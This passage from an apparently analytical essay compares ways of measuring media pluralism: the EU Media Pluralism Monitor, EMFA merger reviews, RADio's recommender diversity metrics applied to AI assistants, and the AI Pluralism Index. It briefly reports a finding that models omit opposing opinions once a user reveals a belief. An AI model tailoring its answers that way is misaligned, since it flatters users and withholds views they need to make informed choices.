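The answers depend on judgement as well. National experts mostly gather existing data, and the centre has another group of experts assess variables that are hard to measure. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a reservation "may" or "clearly" affects free expression, and that choice changes the score by half the scale. Because each country has its own team, a strict team could make its country look riskier than a similar one. The centre publishes its questionnaire and data, so outsiders can challenge individual answers. It could also have teams from two countries code the same sample of questions to find out how much strictness varies.

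Some standards also contain a policy position. Brogi reports that benchmarks were very hard to define for the online environment, where policymakers had not agreed on solutions. The Monitor nevertheless proposed a tax on online platforms to help competition and fund journalism, though few EU governments had considered one in their media policies. A government that opposes such a tax on principle could reasonably object to a higher risk score for not having one.

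The centre released the 2026 edition on 29 June. Average risk in the EU was 49%, and Sweden had the lowest, at 26%, according to *Portugal* (2026), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa. Hungary's risk was 75% and Malta's was 71%, according to BROD's *Media Pluralism, Media Freedom, and Media Literacy in Bulgaria and Romania*. The two concentration indicators, one for media companies and one for digital markets, were among the most problematic, and both showed a very high risk.

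According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *MPM 2025 results* (2025), the 2025 results are not strictly comparable with earlier ones because that edition replaced three risk bands with six and changed or added 40 of the 200 variables. A country's measured risk could therefore have risen that year without any change in its media.

The Monitor covers news and current affairs in any medium, including personalized communication that shapes public opinion, so assistants that answer questions about the news fit within its scope. But NUNS's *#MPM2026 report calls on the EU to take binding measures* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI that the European Federation of Journalists drew from the 2026 report, and these concern journalists' work. AI threatens newsroom jobs, and the Belgian edition of *Elle* published articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. The report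 also recommends including journalists' representatives in revenue negotiations with AI companies. Fewer journalists would leave assistants with less original reporting to use, but a measure of employment can't show how many viewpoints an answer contains.

A national score is also poorly suited to a service that works across borders. If a developer retrained a widely used assistant to avoid one side of a debate, the change could affect all 31 countries at once, and each country's team would have to notice it separately.

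### The European merger test

The European Commission cites the Monitor's results in its annual reports on the rule of law. EUIdeas' *Media pluralism after the EMFA* reports that Article 26 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), an EU law adopted in 2024, requires independent annual monitoring of media markets, with key performance indicators. The monitoring must cover concentration and the impact of online platforms.

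Article 22 of the same law, which has applied since 8 August 2025, governs decisions about individual mergers. It requires every member state to have rules for assessing mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism and editorial independence, but it sets no numerical threshold. Authorities must also consider whether the companies could survive economically without the merger.

Roberta Carlini and Maria Luisa Stasi, writing for the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, found that most governments were not ready. In 2025 only four countries had rules for assessing media mergers separately from competition, and not all four fully met the criteria in Article 22. Sixteen countries used economic criteria alone, and the rest had special procedures only for audiovisual media. The new laws that parliaments had passed mostly repeated the wording of Article 22 without explaining how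 to apply it. The Commission had not yet issued its guidelines when Carlini and Stasi wrote in mid-2026.

The European Board for Media Services, which brings together the national media regulators, adopted its first opinion under the new system in April 2026. It concluded that Indamedia's purchase of the Hungarian business of the Swiss publisher Ringier posed risks to pluralism and editorial independence. Observers regard Indamedia as close to the government. The Board considered audience reach and market position, the broader pattern of ownership in Hungary, and the fact that no national authority had assessed the deal. An index of market shares would have covered only audience reach and market position.

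In Belgium, the Rossel group's purchase of its rival IPM left Rossel owning or co-owning every French-language printed daily newspaper. Belgium had no procedure that met Article 22, so its media regulator turned to the Board. The Board raised concerns about a near-monopoly but declined to issue a formal opinion because the case was "essentially national in nature". The competition authority then approved the merger under light conditions, mainly about editorial independence. Any concentration index would have shown an extreme result, but no authority had both the duty and the procedure to assess pluralism.

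A Dutch case comes closer to what worried Karppinen. When DPG Media bought RTL Nederland, the competition authority attached conditions to protect pluralism. However, it did this as part of a competition assessment, and mostly treated pluralism as one aspect of the quality of the news on offer. This protected something of value to readers, but someone who sees pluralism as a limit on owners' power would have asked how much power the purchase gave DPG Media.

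### Measures derived from theories of democracy

A researcher can state one idea of pluralism and work out what it requires of a metric, instead of combining many ideas. But *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (2020), a review of research from 1999 to 2018, found that empirical studies rarely connected their measures to concepts of diversity.

In *RADio* (2022), Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues made that connection for news recommenders, the software that selects articles for each reader. They studied exposure diversity, the variety that reaches people, using four ideals of democracy that the legal scholar Natali Helberger had applied to recommenders. In the liberal ideal, the recommender helps people pursue their own interests. In the participatory ideal, citizens need shared knowledge of public affairs to play their part. In the deliberative ideal, people weigh opposing arguments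 calmly and on equal terms. Supporters of the critical ideal think calm debate can leave existing power untouched, so they want people to hear voices that the mainstream neglects.

RADio has five measures:

- Calibration compares the recommended articles with what the user has read before, either by topic or by style and complexity.
- Fragmentation compares the news stories that different users receive.
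- Activation compares how emotionally charged the recommended articles are with the articles available.
- Representation compares the balance of viewpoints in the recommendations with a reference, such as the balance in all available articles.
- Alternative Voices compares how prominent people from minority or marginalised groups are in the recommendations and in the available articles.

Supporters of the four ideals should hope for different results. A dash means that the ideal implies no particular value.

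| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the user's topics | Close | Loose | – | – |
| Match with the user's preferred style and complexity | Close | Close | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion to society | Equal | More for neglected views |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

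The same score can therefore count as a success under one ideal of pluralism and a failure under another. If two readers see completely different news, the recommender may be serving their separate interests well, which the liberal ideal favours, but the readers have lost the common ground that the participatory and deliberative ideals require.

All five measures compare two distributions, for which RADio uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

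JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here P and Q are the two lists of shares, and H is Shannon entropy with base-2 logarithms. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The between-model diversity of two equally weighted models is 2 raised to the power of this divergence.

RADio also gives more weight to articles near the top of a list, since readers are more likely to see them. This could matter for long answers. If an assistant gives two arguments for a rent cap and then two against, and each argument is weighted by 1 divided by its position, the arguments in favour get 72% of the weight. An unweighted count would show an even balance. Before using such weights, a researcher would need evidence that people stop reading partway through an answer, as they do with search results.

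The five measures give a direction but no threshold. A supporter of the deliberative ideal knows that fragmentation should be low, but can't tell from the theory whether 0.2 is low enough. RADio also leaves open who should choose the ideal. If a newspaper adopts the deliberative one, readers who dislike the result can switch to another newspaper. A developer whose assistant dominates the market would be choosing for much more of the public, and people who disagreed would have fewer alternatives.

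### One answer for everyone or a different one for each user

RADio's measures are useful for assistants because an assistant, like a recommender, can treat each user differently. It can do so without a stored profile. Mundada and colleagues, for instance, found that models left out opposing opinions once the user had revealed a belief.

Suppose half the residents of a city favour a rent cap and half oppose it, and each user has so far argued only for their own side. RADio's calibration concerns topics and style, but the same calculation works for positions. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence on each measure for four ways an assistant could answer. Lower calibration figures mean a closer match with the user's own position, while lower representation figures mean that each answer is closer to the city's even split.

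| What the assistant does | Calibration | Fragmentation | Representation | Effective number of positions in all answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone both sides equally | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agrees with each user | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Contradicts each user | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Favours the cap in every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |

Combining everyone's answers gives an effective number of 2 in the first three rows, but only the first row has users who see both sides. Calibration is the only measure that distinguishes agreeing with each user from contradicting each user. Low fragmentation alone is not a sign of quality, because fragmentation is also 0 when the assistant tells everyone to support the cap.

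Under the deliberative ideal, an assistant should give everyone both sides. The liberal ideal is easier to reconcile with an assistant that follows each user's interests, although few liberals would defend one that hides counterarguments from a person who wants to make an informed choice. Someone drawn to the critical ideal might object to all four designs, because none includes a position beyond the two dominant ones.

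That objection points to a weakness of the single balanced answer. If 10% of residents wanted an emergency cap but the developer counted only two sides, no user would see the third position. Personalized answers might at least show it to people already interested in it. With a single answer, one company also defines balance for everyone, so the advantages depend on how well that company has listed the positions.

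The critical ideal has its own difficulty, because an unpopular view is not always a neglected one. Landlords may be a minority in the city and still have lawyers, lobbyists and the attention of the local newspaper, so giving more room to the less common position could amplify people who already have plenty of power. This is a good reason for RADio to measure viewpoints separately from the people who express them, but a researcher must still decide which groups are marginalised.

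Developers can let an assistant adapt its explanations to each user without changing the opinions it presents. For example, it could give a nurse and an economist the same arguments about rent caps, using a hospital worker's commute in one answer and a supply curve in the other. In RADio's terms, the answers would match each user's style and complexity but not their positions, much as the participatory ideal recommends against matching topics to each user. A measure that compares wording could wrongly count these differences as fragmentation, so a study of personalization should compare the positions and arguments in the answers.

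The study would also need realistic user accounts. A researcher who asks every question from a new account will see little personalization, even if regular users get a great deal. The researcher could instead create accounts with different conversation histories, say one that has argued for tenants and one for landlords, and ask the same questions from each. A third account with no political history would show which way the assistant leans by default. The answers real users receive would be better evidence, but collecting them would require the developer's data and the users' consent.

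### An index of developers

The AI Pluralism Index applies the composite approach to AI companies. It is unrelated to the similarly named pluralism indicator that the Media and Journalism Research Center is planning for cited sources. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* defines AI pluralism as the degree to which the people affected by AI can shape its objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index scores developers on four equally weighted areas: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability.

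Developers get credit only for practices that leave public evidence. A public consultation counts if the developer publishes how it responded to the contributions, while a general feedback form does not. A language counts if at least three of these four are available in it: the interface, the help pages, the policies and safety information, and a way to complain or appeal. Other indicators cover independent audits, incident reports and model documentation. Each indicator gets a score between 0 and 1.

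Because there is often no public evidence either way, Mushkani defines three scores. One averages only the indicators with evidence, one treats every unknown as 0, and one treats every unknown as 1. In the pilot, which used evidence gathered up to September 2025, OpenAI scored 0.32 on the known indicators and Anthropic 0.20. Mistral AI and Google DeepMind were between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta was near 0.14. But evidence existed for only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic.

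If those percentages are similar across the four parts of the index, OpenAI's score could range from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. The ranges overlap so much that more evidence could easily reverse the ranking. Mushkani describes the early comparisons as a baseline, not a definitive ranking. The index may also favour large companies that can afford to publish extensive documentation, and it underrepresents small community projects.

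Even with complete evidence, the index would not measure viewpoints in answers. A developer could raise its score by publishing an independent audit, without changing any answers. It could also retrain its model to always oppose rent caps, and the score might stay the same. Mushkani starts from the premise that leading systems often produce similar outputs, and argues that this makes differences in governance more important to people choosing a system.

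The index is closer to Karppinen's concerns than a count of viewpoints is, because it addresses whether people outside the company have any influence over the assistant. But the evidence it accepts mainly shows that a process took place. If tenants and landlords both asked a developer to include the emergency option in answers about rent caps, and the developer published a reasoned reply, the consultation could earn credit whether the developer agreed or refused. If the developer agreed, someone would still have to ask the assistant about rent caps to find out whether its answers included the option.
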